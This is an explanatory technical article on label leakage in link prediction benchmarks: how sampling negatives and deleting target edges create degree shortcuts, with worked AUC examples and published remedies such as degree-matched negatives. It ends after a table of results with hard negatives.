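# Label leakage from how positives and negatives are built: link prediction benchmarks and held-out AI evaluation sets

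## How a link prediction test is built and scored

Link prediction is the task of estimating which connections are missing from a network or will appear in it later. Researchers usually test a method by hiding some of the known connections and checking whether the method ranks them above pairs with no known connection. But the hidden connections and the unconnected pairs are chosen in different ways, which can leave patterns in the data that distinguish them. A method that picks up those patterns can score well without predicting anything. This is a form of label leakage, in which a method gets information about the right answer (the label) that it would not have in real use. The same problem can arise in held-out sets for evaluating AI models, where, for instance, different writers may have produced the true and false statements. Networks are easier to start with because researchers can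 often count exactly what the construction of the test adds.

A graph is a set of nodes and a set of edges, each joining two nodes. A node's degree is its number of edges. In a graph of friendships, the nodes are people, and someone with 300 friends has degree 300. If two people share many friends but the data show no edge between them, we can reasonably guess that the data are incomplete. The simplest prediction methods are based on this intuition, according to *Drug-disease networks and drug repurposing* (Polanco and Newman, 2025).

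Social networks use link prediction to suggest friends. Utushkin, Ovsiannikov and D'yakonov (2026), in *Scaling Graph Neural Networks for Friend Recommendation*, describe the system that ranks suggestions on the Russian network VK, whose graph has 194 million users and 28 billion edges. A section of *GiGL* (2025) describes Snapchat's system, which started from the same kind of graph. In drug research, the nodes are drugs and proteins, and an edge links a drug to a protein it acts on, called its target. Laboratories cannot afford to test every combination, so a ranked list of likely pairs is useful. Sankaran, Yadunandan and colleagues (2026), in *MT-RGCN-DTI*, combine the known drug-target edges with a network of similar drugs and a network of similar proteins, and train a neural network on all three.

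### The standard procedure

A graph with n nodes has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs of nodes, and some of those pairs are connected by an edge.

1. Pick a fraction of the edges at random, often 10%. These are the positives. Each is a target edge, meaning an edge whose existence the method has to predict.
2. Delete them. What remains is the residual graph, and the method may use nothing else.
3. Draw an equal number of pairs at random from those with no edge in the original graph. These are the negatives.
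4. Run the method on every positive and negative to get a score, where a higher score means that an edge is more likely.
5. Compare the two sets of scores, usually by computing the AUC.

Most of this procedure dates back to at least 2010, when Lü and Zhou set out the random split, the deletion and the AUC in *Link Prediction in Complex Networks*. It is still used in *Domain matters* (2025), which picks random unlinked pairs for the methods that need negatives and leaves the effect of that choice to other work. Because a method may score well on one random split by chance, careful testers repeat the whole procedure. Polanco and Newman did so 50 times for each method and averaged the results.

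### Computing an AUC by hand

AUC stands for "area under the curve", but there is an easier way to think of it. It is the probability that a random positive gets a higher score than a random negative, with ties counting half:

AUC = (wins + ½ × ties) / comparisons

Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Lü and Zhou illustrate their survey with a graph of five nodes and seven edges. Only the pairs 1–2, 1–4 and 3–4 have no edge. Suppose a tester hides three edges, 1–3, 2–5 and 4–5, and uses the three unlinked pairs as negatives. The remaining edges form a chain, 1–5–3–2–4. One simple method scores a pair by the number of common neighbours, meaning nodes that have an edge to both.

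| Pair | Class | Common neighbours | Product of degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | positive | 1 | 2 |
| 2–5 | positive | 1 | 4 |
| 4–5 | positive | 0 | 2 |
| 1–2 | negative | 0 | 2 |
| 1–4 | negative | 0 | 1 |
| 3–4 | negative | 1 | 2 |

Three positives and three negatives make nine comparisons. The positives 1–3 and 2–5 each score higher than two negatives and tie with the third, 3–4. The positive 4–5 ties with two negatives and scores lower than 3–4. That makes four wins, four ties and one loss. Each tie counts as half a win, so the AUC is (4 + 2)/9, or about 0.67.

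The last column holds the preferential attachment score, the product of the two nodes' degrees in the residual graph. This score does not measure how close together the nodes are, but it has five wins and four ties, for an AUC of (5 + 2)/9, or about 0.78, which is higher than the AUC of the common-neighbour count. A five-node example can't show how well degree predicts links in larger graphs, but it does well there too. In the experiments Aiyappa, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Implicit degree bias in the link prediction task*, a score built from degree alone averaged an AUC of 0.83 over 90 graphs. *Link prediction in complex networks via fusing node centrality and local similarity* (2026) recounts this result.

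The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, and it weighs the whole list evenly. It is therefore a poor guide to the top of the list, the part a drug developer would read. In Polanco and Newman's tests on drugs and the diseases they treat, the method with the best AUC (0.949) got about 27 of its first 100 predictions right, while a method with an AUC of 0.835 got about 73 right.

### Where the negatives come from

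Real graphs are sparse, meaning nearly all pairs of nodes have no edge. VK's users form about 19 quadrillion pairs, of which at most 1.5 in a million are friends. A computer that scored a billion pairs a second would need about seven months to score them all, so a tester has to take a sample. Drug data are far smaller but still sparse. *3DICE*, a drug-target method, uses 13,098 known interactions among 5,089 drugs and 3,286 targets from the DrugBank database, or one for every 1,277 possible pairs.

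On a graph of modest size, the tester can skip sampling and compare the hidden edges with every unlinked pair. Polanco and Newman did this with about 4.36 million unlinked drug-disease pairs, and the preferential attachment score still reached an AUC of 0.72. A random sample of those pairs would have given the same AUC, apart from some noise. The advantage of degree therefore comes from comparing edges with pairs chosen without regard to degree, whether or not those pairs are sampled.

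Other ways of making negatives change what separates the classes. The 3DICE team kept the target from each known pair and attached it to a different drug. Every target then appears as often among the negatives as among the positives, so in the full dataset the target's degree cannot reveal the label, although the drug's degree might. VK's engineers train on suggestions that users saw, with accepted suggestions as positives and ignored or hidden ones as negatives. They therefore do not need to invent negatives, and both classes come from the same list of candidates.

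An unlinked pair may also be an undiscovered positive, since often nobody has checked it. In 2010 Lü and Zhou cited estimates that 99.7% of the molecular interactions in human cells were still unknown. *LNMGAT*, another drug-target method, points out that public drug-target datasets rarely include pairs that a laboratory has confirmed not to interact. It instead trains on negatives that a simpler model rates as unlikely to interact. That probably reduces the number of wrong labels, but a test set built the same way would reward any method that reproduced the simpler model's ranking. *ColdDDI* (2026), a benchmark of interactions between drugs, more cautiously describes its comparison pairs as "sampled-unrecorded".

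How much do undiscovered positives matter for the score? Let μ be the share of unlinked pairs that are in truth edges, and suppose that a method scores these just as it scores the hidden edges. A hidden edge then beats an undiscovered one half the time, and the measured value is

AUC = (1 − μ) × AUC* + μ/2

where AUC* is the value against true negatives only. If μ is 1% and AUC* is 0.95, the measured AUC is 0.9455, so the damage is small and it makes the method look worse, not better. Since AUC* cannot exceed 1, the measured AUC cannot exceed 1 − μ/2. Polanco and Newman use this limit in reverse. Their best AUC, extrapolated to the case where they hide almost no edges, is 0.967, and it implies that at most 6.6% of the unlinked pairs, or about 288,000, are undiscovered treatments. The supposition behind the formula is a strong one, though. Undiscovered treatments may well involve drugs that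 few people have studied, and for those the graph offers a method little to work with.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts test labels because of how the test set was built, not because it reflects the ability being tested. In link prediction, the obvious candidate is node degree, which can differ between positives and negatives for two reasons.

One difference between positives and negatives is a selection effect, which arises because the tester draws them by different procedures. An edge picked at random is a hundred times as likely to include a node with 100 edges as a node with one, while an unlinked pair picked at random from a large, sparse graph is about equally likely to include either node.

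The other is a deletion effect. Making a positive test example removes something from the remaining data, while making a negative does not. In a graph, each deleted edge lowers the degree of both its nodes by one. VK's setup largely avoids this because the model gathers a user's neighbours only from friendships older than the suggestion, whether or not the user later accepted it, so there is no edge to delete.

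Researchers can look for a shortcut by running a blind baseline, a scorer without the information that the task is meant to test. If the baseline reliably scores above 0.5, the test set contains a shortcut. The preferential attachment score can serve as a blind baseline, provided the task is to predict who is linked to whom and not merely who has many links.

Even if a test set contains a shortcut, trained models may not rely on it, because they may have found better evidence or the shortcut may be absent from their training data. The published ranking of methods may also be correct, since a shortcut that helps every method equally doesn't change their order. A tester can check the ranking by scoring every method again with degree-matched negatives, whose nodes have the same degree distribution as those of the positives. Aiyappa and colleagues propose a benchmark of this kind.

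### Contamination and preprocessing leakage

People also use the word "leakage" for two faults with other causes. One is contamination, in which a model is trained on the test items. This is a common worry with language models, because their training text may include published benchmarks. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) does not study language models, but it measures a simple version of contamination in tabular data. Copying a fifth of the test rows, with their labels, into the training set raised the AUC by 0.015 on average over eight datasets. The gain was 0.0255 for random forests, which can memorise single rows, and only 0.0065 for logistic regression, which mostly cannot.

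*bioLeak* (2026) defines preprocessing leakage as occurring when a step that transforms the inputs uses data from outside the training portion. A typical case is rescaling every column by its mean and spread over the whole dataset, including the test rows. Two studies from 2026 suggest that several forms of this leakage hardly matter, although standard references warn against it prominently. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) compared correct and faulty versions of the same analysis on up to 2,047 datasets. Rescaling on the full data changed the mean AUC by 0.000, and other single steps that ignore the labels changed it by about 0.001 at most. A chain of three such steps changed it by −0.007, so the faulty version did slightly worse. In 600 paired comparisons covering five kinds of leakage, Sharma found mean changes of −0.0001 for rescaling and −0.001 for filling in missing values.

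These reassuring numbers do not apply to steps that use the test labels. Target encoding, which replaces a category with the average label of its members, added 0.021 in Roth's experiments and 0.024 in Sharma's when the average included test rows. Choosing the best of ten model configurations by their test scores added 0.040 in Roth's experiments. Roth and Sharma also limit their conclusions to tabular data with independent rows, but the rows of a link prediction test are not independent because pairs share nodes.

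New test items remove contamination, and fitting every step on the training portion removes preprocessing leakage, but neither removes leakage built into the test set. A new test set drawn by the old procedure will have the same gap in degree between positives and negatives. Roth's and Sharma's experiments could not have detected such a gap, because they subtract the score of the correct analysis from the score of the faulty one on the same data, and a shortcut in that data can raise both scores.

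## The target edge: what changes when it is deleted and when it is left in

A tester who hides an edge has to delete it from the graph, or a method could look it up. In a very small graph, we can calculate how deleting the edge changes the scores.

### A five-node example

A small graph has a hub H with edges to A, B, C and D, plus the edge A–B. H has degree 4, A and B have degree 2, and C and D have degree 1. Five of the ten node pairs are edges. The table gives each pair's preferential attachment score, first on the intact graph and then with only that pair's edge deleted. Non-edges keep their scores because they have no edge to delete.

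| Pair | Class | Score, intact graph | Score, own edge deleted | Distance of that score from 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H–A | positive | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| H–B | positive | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| H–C | positive | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| H–D | positive | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| A–B | positive | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| A–C, A–D, B–C, B–D | negative | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C–D | negative | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On the intact graph, every edge scores at least 4 and every non-edge at most 2, so the AUC is 1.0. This perfect score is no evidence of predictive ability, because each edge adds one to both degrees in its own product. When each edge is deleted before it is scored, H–A and H–B score higher than all five negatives, A–B ties with C–D, and the edge scores lower in every other comparison. The AUC is then (10 + ½)/25, or 0.42, which is worse than guessing.

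The leak can remain even when the AUC is below 0.5. The rule "an endpoint has no edges left" now picks out H–C and H–D and no negatives. Used alone, it has an AUC of 0.70, since all the other pairs tie. Scoring each pair by how far its degree product is from 2 gives an AUC of 0.94. That rule was chosen by looking at these ten pairs and would be useless on another graph, but it shows that the degrees still carry information about the label.

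A ring is a less contrived example. Every node has two neighbours, so the degree product is 4 for every non-edge and 1 for every edge once that edge is deleted. Preferential attachment gets an AUC of 0, and a method that prefers low degrees gets 1.0. All nodes have the same degree, so there is no selection effect and the whole difference comes from deletion.

Deletion therefore counteracts the selection effect, which gives positives higher degrees than negatives. It usually lowers the AUC of a fixed rule that favours high degrees, but it inflates the AUC of a trained model that can learn to favour low degrees instead, or that can recognise a node whose last edge has just been deleted.

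### Hiding many edges at once

In the standard procedure the tester hides a whole batch of edges. Suppose each edge has probability b of being in the batch, and take a node with original degree k. If the node belongs to a given positive, that edge is certainly missing, and each of the other k − 1 survives with probability 1 − b. If the node belongs to a negative, all k edges have that chance. On average it keeps

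(k − 1)(1 − b) edges as part of a positive, and

k(1 − b) edges as part of a negative.

The gap is 1 − b for any k, so it matters most for nodes with few edges. With b at 10%, a node with 100 edges keeps 89.1 or 90 of them on average, while a node with two keeps 0.9 or 1.8.

A node with a single edge always ends up isolated if it belongs to a positive, but only with probability b if it belongs to a negative. For a node of degree k, the probabilities are b^(k−1) and b^k, so isolation is 1/b times as likely in a positive. The selection effect weakens this signal, because positives contain fewer low-degree nodes. In a large, sparse graph where every node starts with at least one edge and the average degree is c, an endpoint of a positive is still at least 1/(bc) times as likely to be isolated as an endpoint of a negative. If b is 10% and c is 2.5, it is at least four times as likely.

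This clue depends on how people compile datasets. A node usually enters a network dataset because it has an edge, so if it has none in the residual graph, the tester must have hidden one. In real use, however, a drug with no known targets may have no targets at all.

Which effect is larger on average depends on how much the degrees vary. If the degrees have mean c and variance v, an endpoint of a random edge has c + v/c edges on average before deletion, compared with about c for an endpoint of a random non-edge. Deletion removes one edge, so positives keep the higher average only if v is greater than c. In a graph whose edges are placed independently at random, v and c are about equal, so the two effects roughly cancel. In networks with large hubs, v is much larger than c, so the selection effect is larger.

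The averages don't determine the AUC, though. In the five-node graph, the endpoints of positives keep 1.6 edges on average and those of negatives keep 1.4, yet the AUC is below 0.5 because one isolated node makes the product zero.

On real graphs, preferential attachment can do better or worse than chance. In *FakeEdge*, Dong, Tian and colleagues (2022) tested it on eleven graphs with 15% of the edges hidden. The AUC was 0.920 on a network from the bacterium *E. coli* and 0.901 on a network of political blogs, but 0.482 on Router, a map of internet routers, and 0.445 on Power, an electricity grid. They then added an edge between the two nodes of every test pair, positive or negative, and rescored the pairs. The AUC rose to 0.740 on Router and from 0.717 to 0.840 on the citation network Pubmed, but only to 0.468 on Power.

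The added edge cannot have closed the gap in degree, because it raises the degree of every node in every test pair by one. It more likely moved pairs with an isolated node up from the bottom of the ranking. A hub with 30 edges and a node with none have a degree product of 0, but with one more edge each, the product is 31. In the five-node graph, the same change raises the AUC only from 0.42 to 0.46.

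If a tester matches negatives to positives on their original degrees, deletion still leaves the nodes of positives with 1 − b fewer edges, so a model can use low degree as a shortcut. The tester has to match on degrees in the residual graph instead. *Quantum-Classical Link Prediction on Dark Web Hyperlink Graphs* (2026) does this for link targets. For each hidden link from site u to site v, its sampler keeps u and picks an unlinked site whose number of incoming links in the training graph is closest to v's.

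Some software avoids isolating nodes by never hiding an edge whose removal would disconnect the graph. Chung, Saberi and Austern (2024) split the citation network Cora this way in *Statistical Guarantees for Link Prediction using Graph Neural Networks*. The rule removes isolation as a clue but creates a new selection effect, because only some edges can become positives. In the five-node graph, only the edges of the triangle H, A and B could be positives, while every non-edge includes C or D.

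### Training with the edge present and testing without it

Many current methods are graph neural networks, which give every node a list of numbers and update it in rounds by mixing in the lists of the node's neighbours. Researchers call this message passing. The network then scores a pair of nodes from their lists or from the part of the graph around them.

The network's training positives are usually edges of the same graph that carries its messages. If H–A is a training positive, A receives a message from H because that edge exists, and the network can learn to predict the edge from the message. At test time the target edge is absent, so A doesn't receive that message.

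Node degrees also mislead the network. In a training positive, a node of original degree k still has its target edge, so it has 1 + (k − 1)(1 − b) edges on average, which is b more than in a negative. In a test positive, the target edge has been deleted, so the node averages 1 − b fewer edges than in a negative. If b is 10%, the network trains on positives whose nodes average 0.1 more edges than those of comparable negatives, but it is tested on positives whose nodes average 0.9 fewer.

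Dong and colleagues call a representation of a pair of nodes "edge invariant" if it stays the same whether or not the target edge is present. The number of common neighbours is one example. The preferential attachment score isn't edge invariant, and they prove that ordinary message passing isn't either, because an extra neighbour changes what a node receives. They also prove that an edge-invariant representation removes the mismatch between training and testing, provided the only difference between the two is whether the target edge is present.

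The proposed remedy, FakeEdge, treats the target edge the same way in training and testing. One version adds the edge to every pair, and another removes it from every pair. Two more compute a representation with the edge and one without, then combine them by a plain average or with learned weights. The four versions performed about equally well.

Dong and colleagues tested six models on eleven graphs, with ten random splits of each. The effect was largest on Router:

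| Model | AUC on Router, edge present only in training | AUC on Router, edge removed in both phases |
|---|---|---|
| SEAL | 0.924 | 0.958 |
| SAGE | 0.884 | 0.929 |
| WalkPool | 0.875 | 0.974 |
| PLNLP | 0.864 | 0.950 |
| GIN | 0.843 | 0.957 |
| GCN | 0.607 | 0.961 |

The correction changes which model looks best. GCN, one of the simplest graph neural networks, moves from a distant last to second, and WalkPool overtakes SEAL. GCN's earlier result came from a fault in its training, but researchers publishing a comparison could easily have attributed it to the model's design.

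The gains were smaller on most other graphs. GCN's score rose from 0.849 to 0.920 on Cora but only from 0.888 to 0.895 on a worm's neural network. WalkPool's score stayed at 0.920 on Cora, probably because WalkPool already compares the graph with and without the target edge when it summarises a pair of nodes.

Two further experiments support the explanation. In one, Dong and colleagues trained a small classifier to distinguish the representations of training positives from those of test positives. It separated them well before the correction but poorly afterwards. In the other, they varied the number of message-passing rounds in GIN. The correction improved AUC on Power by a relative 5% with one round and 25% with two. This may be because more rounds let the target edge influence more of the surrounding nodes, but Dong and colleagues did not test this explanation.

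It is harder to tell how much of the corrected score reflects real prediction. When the target edge is deleted in both training and testing, the nodes of positives have 1 − b fewer edges than those of comparable negatives, so the network can learn this difference and use it. Adding the edge to every pair leaves the same clue in another form, because a node whose only edge is the added one probably belongs to a positive. The AUC tables do not separate the gain from this clue from the gain of learning about the rest of the graph. Separately scoring the pairs that have no isolated nodes would be a simple first check.

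### Why low-degree nodes suffer most

*Pitfalls in Link Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three consequences of leaving target edges in the graph. The first is overfitting, where a network can fit its training examples by detecting the target edge instead of learning from other evidence. The second is distribution shift, the mismatch FakeEdge addresses, where the network is then tested on pairs without that edge. The third is implicit test leakage, where the tester leaves the test edges in as well and the network can use them to get the answers.

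All three should affect low-degree nodes most. Zhu and colleagues derive how much the influence of one node on another changes when the receiving node loses one of its d edges:

change = 1 − √(1 − 1/d)

In the simplified network behind this formula, each node averages its neighbours' messages and multiplies the result by the square root of its degree, d. Deleting an edge doesn't change the expected average, but it reduces the multiplier from √d to √(d − 1). The reduction is 100% for a node with one edge, 29% for two, 5% for ten and 0.5% for a hundred. The derivation assumes an untrained network and ignores paths that return to their starting node, so it indicates the direction of the effect better than its size.

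Removing every target edge during training prevents the leak, but an edge that is a target for one pair also carries messages for others. Because a network trains on batches of edges, removing all the targets can leave nodes in the batch with no neighbours. SpotTarget removes a training target edge only if at least one of its nodes has a degree below a threshold. At test time it removes every test edge. The SpotTarget paper reports the better of the results for thresholds of 10 and 20, which gives the method a small advantage over alternatives with nothing to tune.

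The largest gains came on a sparse graph of Amazon search queries and matching products, with an average degree of 1.38. Mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the position of the true edge in the ranked list) rose from 0.044 to 0.659 for SAGE and from 0.060 to 0.694 for GATv2, another graph neural network. About 99.5% of the edges touched a node of degree below five, so SpotTarget removed almost all of the target edges. The experiment therefore supports removal in general but provides little evidence about the threshold. Part of the new score might come from the deletion effect, because a product with a single match loses its only edge when the tester hides it.

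On a dense graph, the average score can hide the harm from leaving target edges in. In a citation network of 2.9 million papers, SAGE scored 0.821 with the training target edges left in and 0.822 with SpotTarget. For test edges with an endpoint of degree one, SpotTarget raised the score from 0.275 to 0.515. Removing all target edges gave 0.486, and removing a random selection of the same size as SpotTarget's gave 0.415. More than half of SpotTarget's gain therefore came from removing target edges, regardless of which ones.

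Removing every target edge gave lower scores than removing none in six of 11 comparisons on dense graphs. On the collaboration network ogbl-collab, a version of GCN trained in small batches did best when no target edges were removed, and SpotTarget also lowered its score.

### Test edges left in the graph

Leaving the test edges in the graph exposes the labels the model is supposed to predict. Zhu and colleagues measured the effect on ogbl-collab using Hits@50, the share of positives that score higher than the 50th-highest-scoring negative.

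| Model | Hits@50, test edges removed | Hits@50, test edges left in |
|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 57.6% | 83.8% |
| SEAL | 55.2% | 99.9% |
| GATv2 | 54.9% | 84.2% |
| GCN, small batches | 50.5% | 75.4% |

SAGE has the best score when the test edges are deleted, but SEAL appears nearly perfect when they are left in, because the part of the graph it examines around each pair then includes the edge it is supposed to predict. On a small network of US airports, where the models already had AUCs of about 0.95, leaving the test edges in added only 0.02 to 0.05. A small gain in AUC therefore doesn't show that a test graph is free of leakage.

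A programmer who adapts a node-classification network to score pairs of nodes can easily forget that the graph still contains the edges the network is supposed to predict. Zhu and colleagues report that the popular library PyTorch Geometric did not support removing target edges when it built training batches, and that the official examples for another library, DGL, omitted the step for four years.

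Newer tools do more to prevent leakage from target edges. By default, *GraphStorm* (2024), a framework for industrial use, keeps validation and test edges out of the training graph and stops training target edges from carrying messages. *Concorde* (2026) masks the positive edges in each batch before scoring them.

Deleting one edge may not be enough if another records the same fact. On the web, two sites often link to each other, so a link from v to u is a strong hint that there is a hidden link from u to v. The dark web study therefore deletes both directions of a hidden pair.

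Rabby and Auer (2026), in *When Graph-JEPA Learns the Wrong Thing*, found a more extreme case. They trained a Graph-JEPA network on a graph of 57,903 scientific articles, divided into claims, pieces of evidence and other elements. A Graph-JEPA learns by predicting the representation of a hidden part of a graph from the visible parts. They then tested whether a simple classifier, called a probe, could tell evidence that supports a claim from evidence that challenges it. The label is the type of an edge, not whether an edge exists.

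With the target edges left in, the probe had an AUC of 1.0000. The network used separate weights for each type of edge, and every piece of evidence had exactly one target edge, either "supports" or "challenges". The probe only had to detect which of the two sets of weights the evidence's representation had passed through. With the target edges masked in both directions, the AUC fell to 0.8535. A score based only on the similarity between the two texts, without the graph, reached 0.8539.

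The remaining 0.85 is also suspect. About 26% of the challenging evidence was exact duplicates of placeholder text, with one string appearing 3,031 times, while the supporting evidence had almost no exact duplicates. Placeholder text resembles a specific claim less than real evidence does, so a probe can score well by detecting the placeholders. Masking the target edges cannot remove this difference, which comes from how the two classes of text were produced.

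### Training negatives that avoid the hidden edges

A tester can delete every target edge correctly and still reveal where the edges were through the training negatives. A model needs negatives for training as well as for testing, and to draw them only from pairs that are truly unlinked, the sampler has to consult the complete graph, including the hidden edges.

Suppose the tester hides H–C in the five-node graph. The residual graph has four edges and six unlinked pairs. If the four edges serve as training positives and the five true non-edges as training negatives, H–C is the only pair that never appears in training. A model that has memorized its training pairs can identify the hidden edge by elimination.

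*Global and local evaluation of link prediction tasks with neural embeddings* (2018) uses such a sampler and acknowledges that the sampler must "implicitly leak information about the test positives". A model may also benefit without memorizing individual pairs, because the excluded negatives are not spread evenly over the graph.

One of the artificial graphs Chung and colleagues use to test their methods has six communities. Two nodes have an 80% chance of being linked if they are in the same community and a 20% chance if they are not. Suppose a tester hides 10% of the edges in that graph. Within a community, 20% of pairs are true non-edges and 8% are hidden edges, so hidden edges make up 8/28, or 29%, of the pairs that look unlinked. Between communities, the figure is 2/82, or about 2%. A sampler that skips hidden edges therefore removes a much larger share of the possible negatives within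 communities than between them, and the model can learn that pairs within a community are rarely negative.

The effect is much smaller in sparse graphs. Suppose 10% of the 13,098 drug-target interactions in the 3DICE data are hidden. A sampler using only the residual graph would draw about 11,800 training negatives from 16.7 million unlinked pairs, and on average about one of them would be a hidden edge. Excluding that one pair reveals almost nothing. But if new negatives are drawn in every pass over the data, the number of excluded draws grows with the number of passes.

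The dark web study also draws its negatives from the complete graph. It first sets aside the test negatives so that neither class of test pair appears in training, which prevents identification by elimination. This does not correct the skew in the remaining pairs, which is probably small if the graph is sparse.

The remedy is to sample negatives using only the residual graph. *Attribute-Enhanced Similarity Ranking for Sparse Link Prediction* (2024) calls this "unbiased training" and draws negatives at random from all pairs that are unlinked in the training graph. Some hidden positives are then labeled as negatives in training, and there may be many of these in a dense community. But anyone who trains on an incomplete network has the same problem, because its missing edges are also among the unlinked pairs.

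## Random non-edges in 90 graphs: how well degree alone can score

Even when a tester deletes every target edge and draws the training negatives only from the residual graph, the test still compares random edges with random non-edges. Random edges include high-degree nodes more often than random non-edges do. From the degrees, we can calculate the AUC that this selection effect produces by itself.

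### Why random edges lead to high-degree nodes

An edge has two ends, so a graph with M edges has 2M ends, and a node of degree k holds k of them. A tester who picks a random edge and then one of its ends at random lands on that node with probability k/2M. If p(k) is the share of nodes that have degree k, and c is the average degree, then

share of positive endpoints with degree k = k × p(k) / c

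This is also why people's friends tend to have more friends than they do.

In a graph of n nodes, a node of degree k belongs to n − 1 − k non-edges. When n is much larger than any degree, that number is almost the same for every node, so the share of negative endpoints with degree k is about p(k).

An example graph has 900 ordinary nodes of degree 2 and 100 hubs of degree 20, with edge ends paired at random. The hubs are 10% of the nodes but hold 2,000 of the 3,800 edge ends, or 53%.

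| Pair | Product of degrees | Share of positives | Share of negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary nodes | 4 | 22% | 81% |
| A hub and an ordinary node | 40 | 50% | 18% |
| Two hubs | 400 | 28% | 1% |

If we ignore the deletion effect, the preferential attachment score has an AUC of 0.82 on this graph. No method can do better on average, because only degree influences which nodes are linked. The best possible friend recommender for this graph would suggest the same 100 hubs to everybody.

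Among scores that use only the two degrees, the degree product also gives the highest possible AUC. By the two formulas above, a pair with degrees k₁ and k₂ is k₁k₂/c² times as common among positives as among negatives. Ranking pairs by this ratio maximizes AUC, and the ratio is the preferential attachment score, k₁k₂, divided by a constant. This holds for any degree distribution, as long as the degrees at the two ends of an edge are unrelated.

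### A formula for the AUC

The size of the effect depends on how unequal the degrees are. Aiyappa and colleagues analyze log-normal degrees, whose logarithms follow a normal distribution. They leave the AUC as an integral, but it has a simple solution. Let m be the mean of the log-degrees and s their standard deviation.

1. For an endpoint of a negative, the log-degree x has a density proportional to exp(−(x − m)²/2s²).
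2. For an endpoint of a positive, we multiply that density by the degree, which is eˣ. Completing the square turns the product into a constant times exp(−(x − m − s²)²/2s²). This is a normal curve with the same spread, moved up by s².
3. The logarithm of the preferential attachment score is the sum of two log-degrees. On average, the sum is 2s² higher for positives than for negatives, and in both classes its variance is 2s².
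4. The difference between a random positive and a random negative therefore has mean 2s² and variance 4s², which is a standard deviation of 2s. The positive wins if the difference is above zero, which happens with probability Φ(2s²/2s).

The result is

AUC = Φ(s)

where Φ(s) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below s.

| Spread s | Degree of a node one standard deviation above the median, relative to the median | AUC |
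|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 times | 0.69 |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 0.84 |
| 1.5 | 4.5 times | 0.93 |

The formula no longer includes the average degree, so the shortcut stays as strong as before if a later version of a dataset doubles every node's number of edges.

Real graphs depart from the assumptions in several ways. Degrees are whole numbers, so many pairs tie. Some graphs have larger hubs than a log-normal curve allows, and in dense graphs, hubs have noticeably fewer non-edges than other nodes. The degrees at the two ends of an edge may also be related, for instance if popular people befriend each other. If the log-degrees at the two ends have correlation r and still follow normal curves, the AUC becomes Φ(s/√(1 + r/2)). For s = 1, this gives 0.81 when r is 0.5 and 0.88 when r is −0.5, so correlation affects the AUC less than spread does.

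The formula also leaves out edge deletion, which is a more serious omission. Φ(s) is never below 0.5, but Dong and colleagues measured 0.445 for preferential attachment on an electricity grid, a sparse graph where losing one edge changes a node's degree a lot. The formula describes only the selection effect and is most accurate when most nodes have many edges.

### Twenty-six methods on 90 graphs

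Aiyappa and colleagues ran 26 link prediction methods on 90 graphs, hiding a quarter of the edges in each. Preferential attachment, which ignores who is linked to whom, came 13th with an average AUC of 0.83, ahead of half the methods. The formula gives about the same AUC when the spread is 0.95. In their published abstract, Aiyappa and colleagues call the performance of degree alone "nearly optimal".

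The test sets therefore contain a shortcut, but a method that scored 0.9 could have used degree, or it could have found communities and common neighbours. Degree-matched negatives can help distinguish these possibilities.

Aiyappa and colleagues draw them as follows.

1. Make a list in which each node appears as many times as it has edges.
2. Draw two entries from the list at random.
3. Discard the pair if both entries are the same node or if the two nodes have an edge.
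4. Repeat until there are enough negatives.

Each entry in the list corresponds to one end of an edge, so the nodes of a negative follow the same k × p(k)/c distribution as those of a positive, apart from the pairs discarded in step 3. In the graph with 100 hubs, 2,000 of the list's 3,800 entries are hubs.

With these negatives, the average AUC of preferential attachment fell from 0.83 to 0.54, and it dropped to last place. Other methods also changed rank, including the graph neural networks GCN and GIN and the older method node2vec, which learns a list of numbers for each node from random walks on the graph. The choice of negatives therefore affects both the scores and which method looks best.

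Step 3 is one likely reason the AUC is 0.54 rather than 0.50. In the example graph, about one in ten pairs of hubs already has an edge, compared with one in a thousand pairs of ordinary nodes. The sampler therefore discards hub pairs more often, which leaves negatives with slightly lower degree products than the positives. The deletion effect, which remains after matching on original degrees, shifts the AUC in the opposite direction, so an AUC near 0.5 could come from these two errors cancelling.

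Aiyappa and colleagues also compared both versions of the benchmark with a recommendation task, in which a method has to suggest likely partners for each node. The degree-matched benchmark agreed with the recommendation results more closely than the standard one. This is plausible because the standard AUC gives credit for ranking a pair of high-degree nodes above a pair of low-degree nodes. That comparison never arises in the recommendation task, which ranks possible partners for one node at a time.

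Aiyappa and colleagues also recommend degree-matched negatives for training. A model trained on random non-edges can reduce its errors by learning which nodes have many edges, but this does not work with matched negatives. They report that their models overfitted less to degree and learned more of the relevant structure when trained with matched negatives.

### Matching in a graph dominated by directories

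How closely a tester has to match the negatives depends on the graph. *Quantum-Classical Link Prediction on Dark Web Hyperlink Graphs* covers 383 sites on the anonymous Tor network and 2,067 links between them. The links have a direction, so preferential attachment scores a pair by multiplying the number of links leaving the source by the number arriving at the target. Fifty-five directory sites, in two groups, send out 94.8% of the links, and 75.5% of all sites link to no other site. About three quarters of random non-edges therefore start at a site with no outgoing links, and preferential attachment scores them zero.

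| How the researchers chose the negatives | AUC of preferential attachment |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.976 |
| Weighted by degree, with separate weights for sources and targets | 0.665 |
| Same source as the positive, target with the closest number of incoming links | 0.550 |

The degree-weighted sampler, adapted from the one by Aiyappa and colleagues, removed most of the advantage but left an AUC of 0.665. Much of the remaining advantage probably comes from discarding linked pairs. Large directories already link to many of the other sites, so the sampler cannot give them as many negatives as they have positives. The third method avoids this by reusing the source of each positive for a negative, so the source's degree is identical in both classes. When the researchers applied the same rule to the training negatives, some sources ran out of unlinked targets, so about 13% of those negatives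 came from the degree-weighted sampler instead.

Testers who worry that random negatives are too easy often use "hard" negatives, which are unlinked pairs that resemble linked ones. A preliminary experiment in the dark web study used five random splits and two kinds of hard negatives, one based on graph structure and the other on the sites' content.

| Method | Random negatives | Hard by structure | Hard by content |
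|---|---|---|---|
| Preferential attachment | 0.978 | 0.985 | 0.989 |
| Classifier using graph features | 0.969 | 0.982 | 0.930 |
| Classifier using the sites' text | 0.961 | 0.981 | 0.824 |

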